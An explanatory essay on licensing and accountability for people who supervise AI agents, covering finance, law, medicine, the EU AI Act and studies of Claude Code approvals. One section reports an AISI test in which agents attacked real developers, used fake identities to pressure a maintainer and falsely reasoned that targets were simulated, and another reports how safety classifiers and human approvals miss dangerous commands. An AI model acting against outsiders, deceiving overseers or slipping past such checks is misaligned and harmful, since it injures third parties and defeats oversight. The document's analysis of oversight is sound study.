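The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk team that does not report to the trader. Firms must also test their systems once a year at twice the highest message and trade volumes of the previous six months. A robotaxi company could test its remote assistance the same way. Such a test might have revealed the risk of a backlog before the San Francisco power cut.

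The automatic switch-off is the most useful of these rules. If an alert had appeared at Knight within five seconds and a supervisor had needed two minutes to understand it and press a button, the firm would still have lost about $20 million at the average rate of loss. If the software stops automatically, the supervisor only has to decide whether to restart it, and can take an hour to do so. Germany's technical supervisors have a similar task after a vehicle stops.

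The regulation does not mention AI, but ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, covered it in a non-binding briefing for national supervisors in February 2026 (ESMA, 2026). According to the law firm Macfarlanes, in their annual self-assessments firms should consider how AI influences their algorithms.

### Britain's named executives

The Knight case left open which individual, if any, should have answered for the missing controls. Britain tries to assign that responsibility before anything goes wrong. Its Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and now covers most financial firms. A regulator must approve each senior manager in advance, and the firm must file a written statement of that person's responsibilities. If a bank has made one executive responsible for its technology, the regulator can identify that person from the statements.

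The executive is not automatically liable for every failure in that area. The regulator must prove that the firm broke a rule, that the manager was responsible for the activity concerned, and that the manager did not take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. (Parliament had originally planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the idea before the regime began.)

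In 2018 the bank TSB moved its customer accounts to a new computer system, and the failures that followed disrupted service for many of its 5.2 million customers. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. The next year, the Prudential Regulation Authority fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 under one of the regime's conduct rules, which also requires managers to take reasonable steps. He had not made sure the bank had adequate assurance that its main technology supplier was ready.

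Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, nominated managers can go to prison only for dishonesty about safety. The Senior Managers Regime in finance also covers carelessness, but with a lighter penalty. If a similar rule applied to robotaxis, the executive responsible for remote operations would have to show what they did about an understaffed control room.

Below the executives, firms must certify each year that certain employees are fit for their jobs, including people who approve the use of a trading algorithm and people who monitor whether it complies with the rules. Under this form of employer certification, a new employer must also ask for references covering the past six years, and previous employers in the regime must disclose relevant misconduct. In July 2025 the Treasury proposed replacing the certification rules with lighter ones. The references would be worth keeping, because they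 take little effort and help stop a bad record from disappearing when someone changes jobs.

### Lawyers and invented cases

American lawyers have long answered for work they delegate. The American Bar Association's model rules, which most states have adopted in some form, require a lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that nonlawyer assistants act in keeping with the lawyer's professional duties. In July 2024, the association's ethics committee applied these rules to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512. Under the opinion, law firm managers should set clear policies on using generative AI, and supervising lawyers should make sure their colleagues are trained and follow those policies.

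How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. If a lawyer wants an AI tool to summarise hundreds of contracts, the committee accepts that reading every contract may be unnecessary, provided the lawyer has already tested the tool on a smaller set. That is sensible for work with many small steps, but it does not excuse a lawyer who submits a legal argument to a court without reading the cases it cites, because by signing, the lawyer vouches for the whole document.

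Courts have punished many lawyers for citing cases that an AI system invented. In February 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined a lawyer $3,000 and removed him from a case against Walmart. The judge also fined two of his colleagues $1,000 each for signing the same document without checking it. In September 2025 a California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in his opening brief were false.

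In July 2025 Anna Manasco, a federal judge in Alabama, concluded that fines were not stopping lawyers from filing invented citations. She reprimanded three lawyers from the firm Butler Snow, disqualified them from the case and referred them to the state bar. One had put invented citations into two motions. Another, who led the practice group, had left the checking to others. Manasco did not punish the firm, which had warned its lawyers about AI and required them to get approval before using it. Her decision shows one way to divide blame between an employer that took reasonable precautions and employees who ignored them.

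Lawyers had strong reasons to check the software's work, since they could lose their livelihood and an opponent could expose an invented case within minutes. By the end of 2025, a database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin still listed more than 500 such incidents worldwide, although many involved people without a lawyer. A personal licence ensures that a court knows whom to punish, but it evidently does not guarantee that the holder will do the checking.

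### Doctors, and a Utah trial without them

The Federation of State Medical Boards similarly said in 2024 that doctors who choose to use AI are responsible for how they respond to its recommendations. If software suggests the wrong dose and a doctor prescribes it, a medical board will ask whether a competent doctor would have noticed the error. American device law also relies on doctors to check software. It exempts some software that advises doctors from regulation as a medical device, partly on the condition that the doctor can independently review the reasons for its advice.

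That arrangement needs a doctor to make the decision. In January 2026 Utah began a trial meant to handle some routine work without a doctor. In the trial, the company Doctronic uses an AI agent to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs that treat long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The agent can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

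Utah agreed not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state has not given the software a medical licence, but the contract works rather like an operator licence, because Doctronic would lose this protection if it broke the terms.

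The state's promise covers only its own enforcement, so it should not stop an injured patient from suing. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI system. It is still unsettled whether such a lawsuit should treat the agent as a careless doctor or a defective product. While doctors still approve renewals, a patient might also sue the doctor who approved a wrong renewal.

Doctors review the agent's output for the first 250 patients, and after that an escalation procedure is supposed to pass difficult cases to a human. In May, with the trial still in this first phase, the company reported results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

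At those rates, the agent would recommend 720 renewals for every 1,000 requests, and doctors would disagree with about 65 of them. How alarming that is depends on why they disagree. A doctor might object because a patient needs a blood test first, and that test could be urgent or able to wait a month. The sample was small and the reviewers worked with Doctronic, so the state's AI office has started an independent review.

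Agreement also can't reveal a mistake that the doctor and the agent share. For example, if a patient forgets to mention a new heart medicine and the reviewing doctor sees only what the agent saw, both will approve the renewal and the result will count as a success. The patient's medical record could expose the problem, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether the trial should require access to it. A fairer test of the agent would give some reviewers the full record and hide the agent's recommendation until they had made their own decision.

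The trial has also caused a dispute about who should regulate it. Utah's Medical Licensing Board wrote to the AI office about the trial in April, according to ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*. Medical Economics' *Can AI safely renew your patients' prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the clinicians in charge of medical licensing felt blindsided. They have good reason to object, because they would normally investigate a bad prescription and the trial leaves them no licence holder to investigate.

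### What the EU AI Act asks of an overseer

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, does not depend on an existing profession. Its main rules on human oversight apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education, credit scoring and policing. Article 14 is addressed to the provider, usually the company that developed the system. The provider must design it so that the person overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

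- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

If an employer uses AI to rank 400 job applicants, a recruiter who sees only the top ten names can't oversee the system in this sense. At a minimum, she would need to know what the ranking was based on, be able to look at the rejected applicants, and be free to interview one of them. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act also normally requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

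Article 26(2) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. A junior recruiter who could be disciplined for overruling the software would not have the necessary authority, however good her training.

These two articles come close to setting fair conditions for blaming a supervisor personally, since they deal with knowledge, authority and working tools. They are weakest on time, because neither limits how many decisions one person may oversee. The recruiter might have eight minutes for all 400 applicants. The Act does not say that "necessary support" includes enough time, though a regulator could argue that it does.

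Article 4 extends beyond high-risk AI systems. Since February 2025 it has required providers and deployers to take measures to give their staff sufficient "AI literacy", taking account of their experience and how they use the system. The European Commission later proposed replacing this with a duty on itself and national governments to encourage such training. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) lists AI literacy among the provisions that the final amendment changed. Neither the original article nor the Commission's proposal required an exam or a certificate.

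That amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the duties for high-risk systems, including those in Articles 14 and 26, days before most of them were due to apply. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI that forms part of certain regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, the duties apply from 2 August 2028. An employer that puts an untrained person in charge of its ranking software does not yet breach Article 26(2).

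### Competent people without a licence

Even after December 2027, nobody will need a licence to oversee a high-risk system. The deployer will decide who is competent, and the Act sets no exam, minimum training or register of overseers. A deployer that breaks Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The Act imposes no penalty on the overseer, even one who approved every ranking without reading it.

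There are reasonable arguments for leaving it this way. High-risk systems do very different work, so one exam could not cover a recruiter, a border guard and an engineer at a water company. Many overseers will also belong to a profession with its own licence. But some, such as the recruiter, don't, and an authority checking her competence would have to rely mainly on her employer's account of her training.

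| Regime | Who must be competent | Who decides that they are |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FINRA registration | Main designers and supervisors of share-trading algorithms | FINRA, by exam |
| EU trading regulation | Staff who manage and monitor algorithms | The firm |
| Britain's Senior Managers Regime | The responsible executive | The regulator, before appointment |
| Law and medicine | The professional who uses AI | A licensing body, though usually without testing AI skills |
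| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The overseer of a high-risk system | The deployer |

Many AI agents will fall outside Articles 14 and 26 because the Act classifies systems mainly by their purpose, not by how independently they act. An agent that screens job applicants is normally high-risk. An agent that writes and installs software, pays suppliers or answers a company's email usually is not, even if it works without supervision and could spend all the company's money. Knight's router would not have been high-risk either, because share trading is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

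Driverless cars and most drones are also largely outside these articles. The Act leaves vehicles and aircraft to their own safety laws, which lawmakers are supposed to bring into line with its requirements over time.

A company can change an agent's purpose after buying it. Suppose a manager asks a general office agent, used for booking meetings and drafting letters, to choose the best five of 60 job applicants. Under Article 25, the firm may then have turned an ordinary system into a high-risk one and taken on the provider's duties as well as the deployer's, probably without the manager noticing. An agent that only converts the 60 CVs into a common format could qualify for an exemption for narrow procedural tasks, unless it also builds profiles of the applicants. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification in 2026, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. Employers will need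 clear answers to cases like these before they can tell which of their staff are overseers.

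## What a supervisor of AI agents can notice and stop

The EU AI Act requires a competent person to oversee each high-risk system, on the assumption that such a person can notice the system's mistakes in time to stop them. The evidence so far suggests that people supervising AI agents do this poorly when they approve actions one at a time, and better when they judge a plan or when something visibly fails.

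### How people supervise agents

Most of the public evidence concerns coding agents, which write and run software. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally showed users each command before running it and asked them to approve or refuse. Users can also approve certain commands in advance, so that the agent runs them without asking. Some users review only the finished work. At Nuro, one of the driverless-car companies that answered Senator Markey, agents work overnight and return finished code for review by morning, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

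Some developers watch many agents at once, usually with the help of another agent. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes a "manager agent" that delegates work, keeps checking the results and passes on only the decisions a person must make. He thinks people who work this way may already be running hundreds or thousands of agents. Developers also mix these methods. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes ad hoc habits that range from configuring the agent to checking its work.

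As people gain experience with an agent, they more often let it act without asking for approval. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. The higher rate may be a good sign, but it doesn't show that they catch more mistakes, because a new user can refuse a bad command when the request appears, while someone who has turned the requests off can only object by interrupting.

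By June 2026 about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and many of those rules allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approvals switched off.

In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code on its consumer and team plans, replacing individual approvals. A separate AI classifier checks the riskier actions and blocks those it judges dangerous. The agent then usually tries a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to individual approvals. The user's job is now closer to that of a Waymo assistant, who hears from a car only when it needs help.

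### Approving one action after another

Claude Code users approved 97% of the agent's requests to take a single action. Anthropic suggests that many users were clicking without reading, but the figure alone doesn't prove it, because most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

Anthropic's experiment is much stronger evidence. The company paid 1,053 professional testers to take part in a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers caught about 17% of these commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. That decline is worrying because, according to Anthropic, people use Claude Code for an average of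 20 hours a week.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to replace human approval with its own classifier, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had no project to protect, and people with something to lose may be more careful. But they would have to be several times more careful for their approval to be a reliable safeguard. The testers caught six commands that the classifier allowed. If people behaved the same way alongside the classifier, adding their approval would raise the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

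Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker, because people who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

The classifier also makes mistakes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

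People have an advantage in catching an agent's misreading of their instructions, because they know what they meant. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to cancel "my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The user could have spotted the mistake at once if the agent's approval request had made clear whose job it was. If the request had shown only a long command and a reference number, the user's knowledge would not have helped.

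Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents but only 3% of its requests to take single actions. This may be partly because a plan is easier to compare with what the user wanted. But some users who rejected a plan will have changed their minds, so the 39% doesn't measure how many errors they caught.

### Checking finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in some tasks, visibly failed in others, and in the rest contained a defect that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it.

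Dissanayake and colleagues also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Several described staying busy with an agent without thinking about what it was doing, for example by repeatedly telling it to fix whatever had gone wrong. An employer's log showing that a worker opened a file, scrolled through it and clicked "approve" would therefore be poor evidence that the worker had evaluated the file.

Experts are also easy to steer. In *Who's Aligned to Whom*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 analysts an AI agent and asked them for a policy recommendation. According to Turner's *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026), the analysts were evaluating an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. They had to make several decisions with two defensible answers, such as whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per unit of operating cost. Unknown to the analysts, a random draw determined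 which answer the agent would favour.

The analysts chose the agent's answer in 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half then rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent.

Neither answer was wrong, so there was no error to catch, and following reasonable advice is not negligent. But a supervisor could honestly describe a choice as their own when the agent had largely determined it, which is a problem for anyone who investigates the decision later. The session record would be better evidence than the supervisor's memory.

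None of these three experiments tested whether training would help. Explanations look like a doubtful remedy. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people were less likely to follow wrong AI advice when the software made them think first, for instance by deciding for themselves before they saw the advice, than when it gave them simple explanations. In the farming study, the agent gave honest reasons for its preferred answer, and most analysts repeated them. Anthropic's classifier also did worse in testing when it could read the agent's messages and the results of its actions, so Anthropic withholds both from it.

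### Green's critique of human oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) is the best-known case against relying on human oversight. Green surveyed 41 policies that required people to oversee algorithms used by governments, and argued that people mostly can't do what these policies expect, because they follow bad recommendations and override good ones. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a faulty algorithm seem acceptable and lets the agency that chose it avoid responsibility. His argument is close to Elish's about moral crumple zones, though Green was writing about the oversight rules.

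Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their planned oversight works. The public would be able to review both before the agency went ahead.

Green was writing mainly about software that gives an official a recommendation or a score, such as a defendant's risk of reoffending. An agent may ask for dozens of decisions in an afternoon, and the experiment with dangerous commands suggests that people get worse at judging requests as they accumulate. The farming study suggests that experts may not realise how far they have deferred. Both results support Green's pessimism. But human oversight can still work, because people do notice visible failures and push back on plans.

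His demand for evidence also looks more practical than it did in 2022. Any company can insert a harmless test command into its employees' work and count how many refuse it. If only 14% do, the company can hardly tell a regulator that human approval makes its agents safe.

### The test that reached real people

In July 2026 an agent that was supposed to attack a simulated computer network tried to insert malicious code into a real software project. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was running the test. AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

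AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity. It wanted to measure the most the models could do, and such settings were common in this kind of testing. AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules, but agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

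In the most serious case, the agent submitted malicious code to a public software project on GitHub and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI has found no evidence of resulting harm.

The activity took place between 25 and 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They had the authority to act, but they had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

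With such monitoring, a reviewer should have been able to spot the problem fairly easily, because an agent assigned to a simulated network was contacting a real project. Noticing this did not require understanding the malicious code, and it is much simpler than finding a hidden defect in finished work.

The agent's own account would have been unreliable. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that the model often wrote, for invalid reasons, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. They warn that such reasoning could make monitoring harder. When they replayed the situation in a safe simulation, six of the seven models tested often continued the attack, even though they said, when asked directly, that it would harm real people. A supervisor therefore can't assume that an agent will stop because it has correctly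 said its plan is harmful.

After the incident, AISI scanned about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic has described separate incidents in cybersecurity tests of its own models, in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. A supervisor who trusted that description of the test would have had little reason to look for harm to outsiders.

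The Record reported that these disclosures had raised questions about liability. In the AISI case a negligence claim would probably fail because nobody appears to have suffered any damage, as with the Austin school bus. But suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and it had destroyed the files of a business that used the project. AISI had no relationship with that business. It had, however, started the agent and connected it to the internet, so it would have made matters worse, in the terms of *Tindall*, and could not argue that it had merely failed to help. (English law is reluctant to compensate purely financial losses, which could still defeat part of the claim.)

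The main dispute would be whether AISI should have foreseen the danger. AISI did not anticipate that agents would target real people, but it accepts that it was too slow to revisit an earlier judgement about internet access as models improved. A company that ran the same test today would find it much harder to argue that the danger was unforeseeable.

Blaming the staff on duty would be unfair, because they had no tool that showed them the problem as it happened. The organisation chose to run the test without live monitoring.

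A project maintainer with no connection to the test stopped the code, succeeding where most of Anthropic's testers failed. The maintainer was protecting the project from an unfamiliar contributor and had good reason to be suspicious, whereas the testers were approving requests from an assistant that had been useful all session.

### How agents differ from vehicles and drones

The rules for remote supervisors of vehicles and drones depend on physical facts that often don't hold for agents.

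| | Driverless vehicle | Delivery drone | AI agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed of action | About 14 metres a second at 50 km/h | Flights last minutes, but a collision can develop in seconds | One command can affect thousands of files or machines |
| Operating conditions | Particular roads, areas and weather | An approved area and a maximum height | Whatever accounts and tools the user connects |
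| Safe stopped state | Stationary, preferably out of traffic | On the ground | Usually easy to pause, but completed actions remain |
| Visibility of errors | Bystanders see a crash or an illegal pass | Bystanders see a crash | A defect may stay hidden for months |
| Physical location | One road in one jurisdiction | A flight area near its base | User, computers and victim may be in different countries |

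An AI agent can usually wait for a supervisor's answer without causing harm. A coding agent that waits overnight before deleting a database normally only delays its user, whereas a robotaxi that waits for an answer at a junction may block an ambulance. A company that uses agents can therefore require human approval for irreversible actions with much less disruption than a robotaxi company could. It should keep such requests rare, or its employees will soon approve them out of habit.

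Stopping an agent does not undo its work, however. AISI ended its runs within an hour, but then had to work with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. Stopping halfway can make things worse, for example if an agent has moved only half of a company's customer records to a new system. An engineer would have to decide in advance when it is safe to stop that task.

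An agent's speed also limits what a person watching live can prevent. In one incident inside Anthropic, an agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 parts of a computing system and had lined up further deletions. A classifier flagged the commands before they ran. A person who noticed the commands only as they started running would probably have been too late to save many of the programs.

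Operating conditions are the easiest of the five to improve. By default, Anthropic's classifier treats only the code repository the user is working in as trusted, and everything else as outside. This boundary resembles a drone's approved area, except that the user can extend it by changing a setting. Records are also better than for most physical accidents, because a transcript can preserve each command an agent gave, even if nobody read it at the time.

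### Paid supervisors and consumers

Unlike a consumer, an employer can lock the agent's settings, give staff time to check its work and have a second person review risky changes. Garner Health, for example, set auto mode as the default for all 550 employees. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish measures of how well they oversee the agents on their own systems. Publishing these measures would let outsiders check at least some professional supervision.

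Millions of consumers now run personal agents that can send emails or buy things for them. They have no training and no colleague to take over while they sleep, and many could not interpret a computer command. The provider also chooses most of what they see. When Anthropic changed Claude Code's default in August, it gave administrators of large companies' accounts time to review the change first. Individual subscribers who had never chosen a setting got a notice in the product, and their new sessions started in auto mode. The EU AI Act's duty to appoint competent overseers doesn't cover purely personal use.

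It would be unreasonable to call a consumer negligent for approving one bad command after fifty harmless ones, since only about 5% of professional testers caught one at that stage. It is fairer to expect consumers to decide which accounts the agent may use, set a spending limit and respond to a clear warning. Most people would say that someone who connects an agent to a bank account, ignores an alert about a strange payment and lets it go through has made a careless choice.

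The line between personal users and professional supervisors is not always clear. A hairdresser might use a personal agent to arrange a holiday in the morning and to answer customers in the afternoon. She is a professional supervisor only in the afternoon, though her subscription, settings and training have not changed.

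## Designs for credentialing and holding to account the supervisors of AI agents

As of December 2026, no jurisdiction is known to license people to supervise AI agents in general. FINRA's registration for supervisors of trading algorithms comes closest, but it covers only one industry. Legislators have shown more interest in licensing or registering the companies that supply agents. Private training firms sell certificates to people who supervise agents.

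### Certificates, bills and proposals

In June 2026 Certiprof (2026), a certification company, launched a certificate for "AI agent managers". Its chief executive said that organisations were assigning AI governance to managers who had no formal framework for it. Tonex's *Certified Human-AI Oversight Professional (CHAIOP)* is a private course on governance models, compliance and the auditing of AI tools. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists it in a public training catalogue, and a job applicant could easily present that listing as official approval. No law requires either certificate, and losing one would not stop anyone from supervising agents.

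Joshua W proposes on the forum LessWrong that everyone who uses an advanced AI system should have to hold an "AI Driver's Licence". An international standards body such as ISO would define the minimum technical and ethical training, independent organisations would issue the licences, and governments would enforce the rule through audits and penalties. The requirement would cover a student who uses a powerful model to revise for an exam as well as someone who runs hundreds of agents.

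Some laws require human involvement but do not require the person to be licensed. California's No Robo Bosses Act forbids employers to discipline or dismiss a worker solely on the output of an automated system. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) explain in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that a human must "corroborate" the output if the employer relies mainly on the system. Hale (2026) reports in *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* that the governor has signed the act. China issued guidelines on agents in May 2026. City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations* reports that users must keep the final decision, and that sectors such as healthcare will face compulsory standards, government filing and product recalls.

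Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026 and still before a Senate committee, would register the companies that provide agents to consumers. Providers would have to follow users' instructions, keep auditable records in real time and act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains. The Federal Trade Commission could remove a provider from the register. The bill does not settle who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake.

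The most detailed proposal is in medicine. Cicero Institute's *The AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would license companies to treat patients through AI. A licensed clinician can intervene in its "supervised" category, while software in its "fully autonomous" category can diagnose and prescribe without a person considering each case. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), legislators introduced earlier versions in Idaho and Iowa this year, and neither passed. ALEC, which circulates model bills among conservative state legislators, has a draft of the same proposal called the *Clinical AI Services Act*. Nurses and doctors have warned that the bill would weaken patient protections, according to *Healthcare workers warn*, from the trade union AFT.

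Other proposals would license the software itself. Penn LDI, a health policy institute, reports that the physician Eric Bressman and his co-authors want to license AI much as states license clinicians who practise under supervision. Bergman told Penn LDI how this could work in a rural clinic. The AI would first have to match the median human score on the national medical exams. Clinicians would then review its cases for a period, as they do with a junior doctor. After that, it would get a licence for a narrow set of tasks, renewable every year or two. Nonalgorithmic's *Who sets the rules of engagement for AI agents?* (2026) reports an objection from Joshua Sharfstein, a former senior official at the US drug regulator, that an agent is still "a technology product sold for profit" and can affect more patients in a day than any clinician. The American Medical Association took a middle position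 in October. It would authorise an AI system for a defined clinical task, but does not regard this as a licence to practise medicine.

### Five designs

Lawmakers who want supervisors of AI agents to be competent and accountable could adapt five arrangements from other fields. The table lists what each might require.

| Design and source model | Who is covered | What is tested | What records are kept | Sanction |
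| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal licence (FINRA registration) | Everyone who approves agents' actions or can stop them | Ability to find errors in recorded cases, in a state exam | A public register of holders and their discipline | Suspension or a ban |
| Employer certification by task (California's remote assistants) | Each employee, for each type of decision | The company's own test, then planted errors during work | Scores, hours and requests per hour | Loss of the certificate, then retraining |
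| Named executive (Britain's Senior Managers Regime) | One senior manager | Fitness for the post, before appointment | The manager's responsibilities and decisions | A fine or a ban from senior posts |
| Operator licence (Japan's driverless permit) | The company | Its safety plan, and a drill in which it stops its agents | Agents' actions, software versions and staff on duty | Fines, new conditions or suspension |
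| Compulsory insurance (Germany's driverless vehicles) | The company | Whatever the insurer decides to check | Incidents and claims | Higher premiums, or no cover and so no permission to operate |

The value of a personal licence depends on its exam. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares two ways of checking human oversight. One is a checklist, with items such as whether the overseer knows about automation bias. The other is a trial in which overseers watch a system for a set time while researchers record which errors they detect and whether they override them correctly. An employer could tick the automation bias item after showing staff a ten-minute video, so a licence should depend on a trial. The examiner would need to count how many of the system's correct actions the candidate refused, because otherwise anyone could pass by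 refusing everything. Even a good trial can't show whether people stay alert at work, because candidates in an exam expect errors.

Employer certification can solve that problem with planted errors, and it can match the test to the job. It fails when the company sets an easy test or didn't think to require certification for the task that went wrong. For example, a company may test the people who approve payments but not the engineer who updates the software.

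A named executive can hold both groups to account if the post carries authority over them. In many companies, one manager runs customer service and another runs technology, so neither might take responsibility for an update to a customer service agent. The regulator should make the company choose one manager to be responsible. The Cicero Institute proposes a weaker version, a "designated responsible official" who receives legal notices and certifies the company's filings. That official might be punished for a false filing but need not have any authority over the agents.

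The danger with an operator licence is that the regulator will approve plans without examining them. Under the Cicero bill, if the state takes more than 90 days to decide on a complete application (or 120 if it needs an ethics review), the company can get a provisional licence by swearing that it meets the requirements. That licence lasts up to another 90 days while the state decides. Companies fairly complain about slow regulators, but an understaffed agency would be licensing agents it had never tested.

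Because insurers have money at stake, they may inspect more carefully than an agency would. But they have little claims history, and a single bad update can produce thousands of claims on the same day. An insurer that can't estimate this risk may exclude it from the policy, leaving people without cover when they most need it.

### Three hours of wrong refunds

Suppose an online shop runs 400 agents, which together issue 12,000 refunds an hour. Refunds above $200, about 2% of the total, go to ten employees for approval. The shop then installs an update that makes the agents refund the list price instead of the discounted price the customer paid. A third of refunds are now too high, by an average of $20. The shop overpays by $80,000 an hour, or $240,000 in three hours.

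| Design | Who would answer | Evidence that would decide it | Likely effect on the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal licence | The ten approvers | Whether their screens showed the price paid | Small, unless an approver could stop every agent |
| Employer certification | The approvers, to their employer | Whether their training covered this error | Small, unless it also covered the engineers |
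| Named executive | The manager responsible for the agents | What she required before an update | Moderate; she could have ordered a trial |
| Operator licence | The company | Whether it met its conditions on updates and payment checks | Large, if there were such conditions |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, but only for losses the policy covers | The policy and the record of the update | Small, unless the insurer demanded checks |

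The approvers look responsible because their names are on some of the wrong refunds. Over the three hours, the ten of them handled about 720 requests, or one every two and a half minutes each. If large refunds were typical, about 240 of these were wrong. If the screen showed the refund but not the price paid, the approvers had no way of knowing. If it showed both side by side, a licensing body could reasonably ask why ten people missed the difference so often.

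But the ten approvers never saw the other 98% of refunds. In Anthropic's experiment with professional testers, about 14% refused a dangerous command. If each approver independently had the same chance of catching the error, the chance that at least one did would be 77%. The true figure would probably be lower, because all ten saw the same screen layout. And an approver who refuses one refund leaves 400 agents still paying. Someone who noticed after ten minutes and could stop all the agents would have limited the loss to about $13,000, so the authority to stop them matters at least as much as the skill to spot the error.

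The operator licence would most likely have prevented the loss, because its conditions apply before the update goes live. One condition could require testing each update on four agents for an hour and checking the results. The four agents would have issued 120 refunds, about 40 of them wrong, and lost $800. Another condition could require blocking any refund larger than the original payment, which would have prevented the loss entirely. A cap on total payments would work less well. If the average refund is normally $60, the shop pays out $720,000 an hour, and the fault raises this by only 11%, an increase that the first working day after Christmas could also cause.

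This is not a reason for governments to license companies to issue refunds. The shop lost its own money, and it can add these checks whenever it likes. Liability insurance would help little, since it covers other people's losses. A sensible board would do no more than make one executive responsible for the agents.

An outside rule is easier to justify if the update instead makes refunds $20 too low. The company has less reason to look for this error, because it gains $240,000 from 12,000 customers, few of whom will notice or think $20 worth an argument. The rule could simply require the company to compare each refund with the original payment, keep the results and repay any shortfall without waiting for a complaint.

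### The same failure in prescribing

Now suppose the 400 agents renew 4,000 prescriptions an hour, and ten doctors decide the difficult cases. A faulty update stops the agents from checking for one dangerous combination of two drugs. In three hours they issue 12,000 renewals, including 60 for one of these drugs to patients who already take the other.

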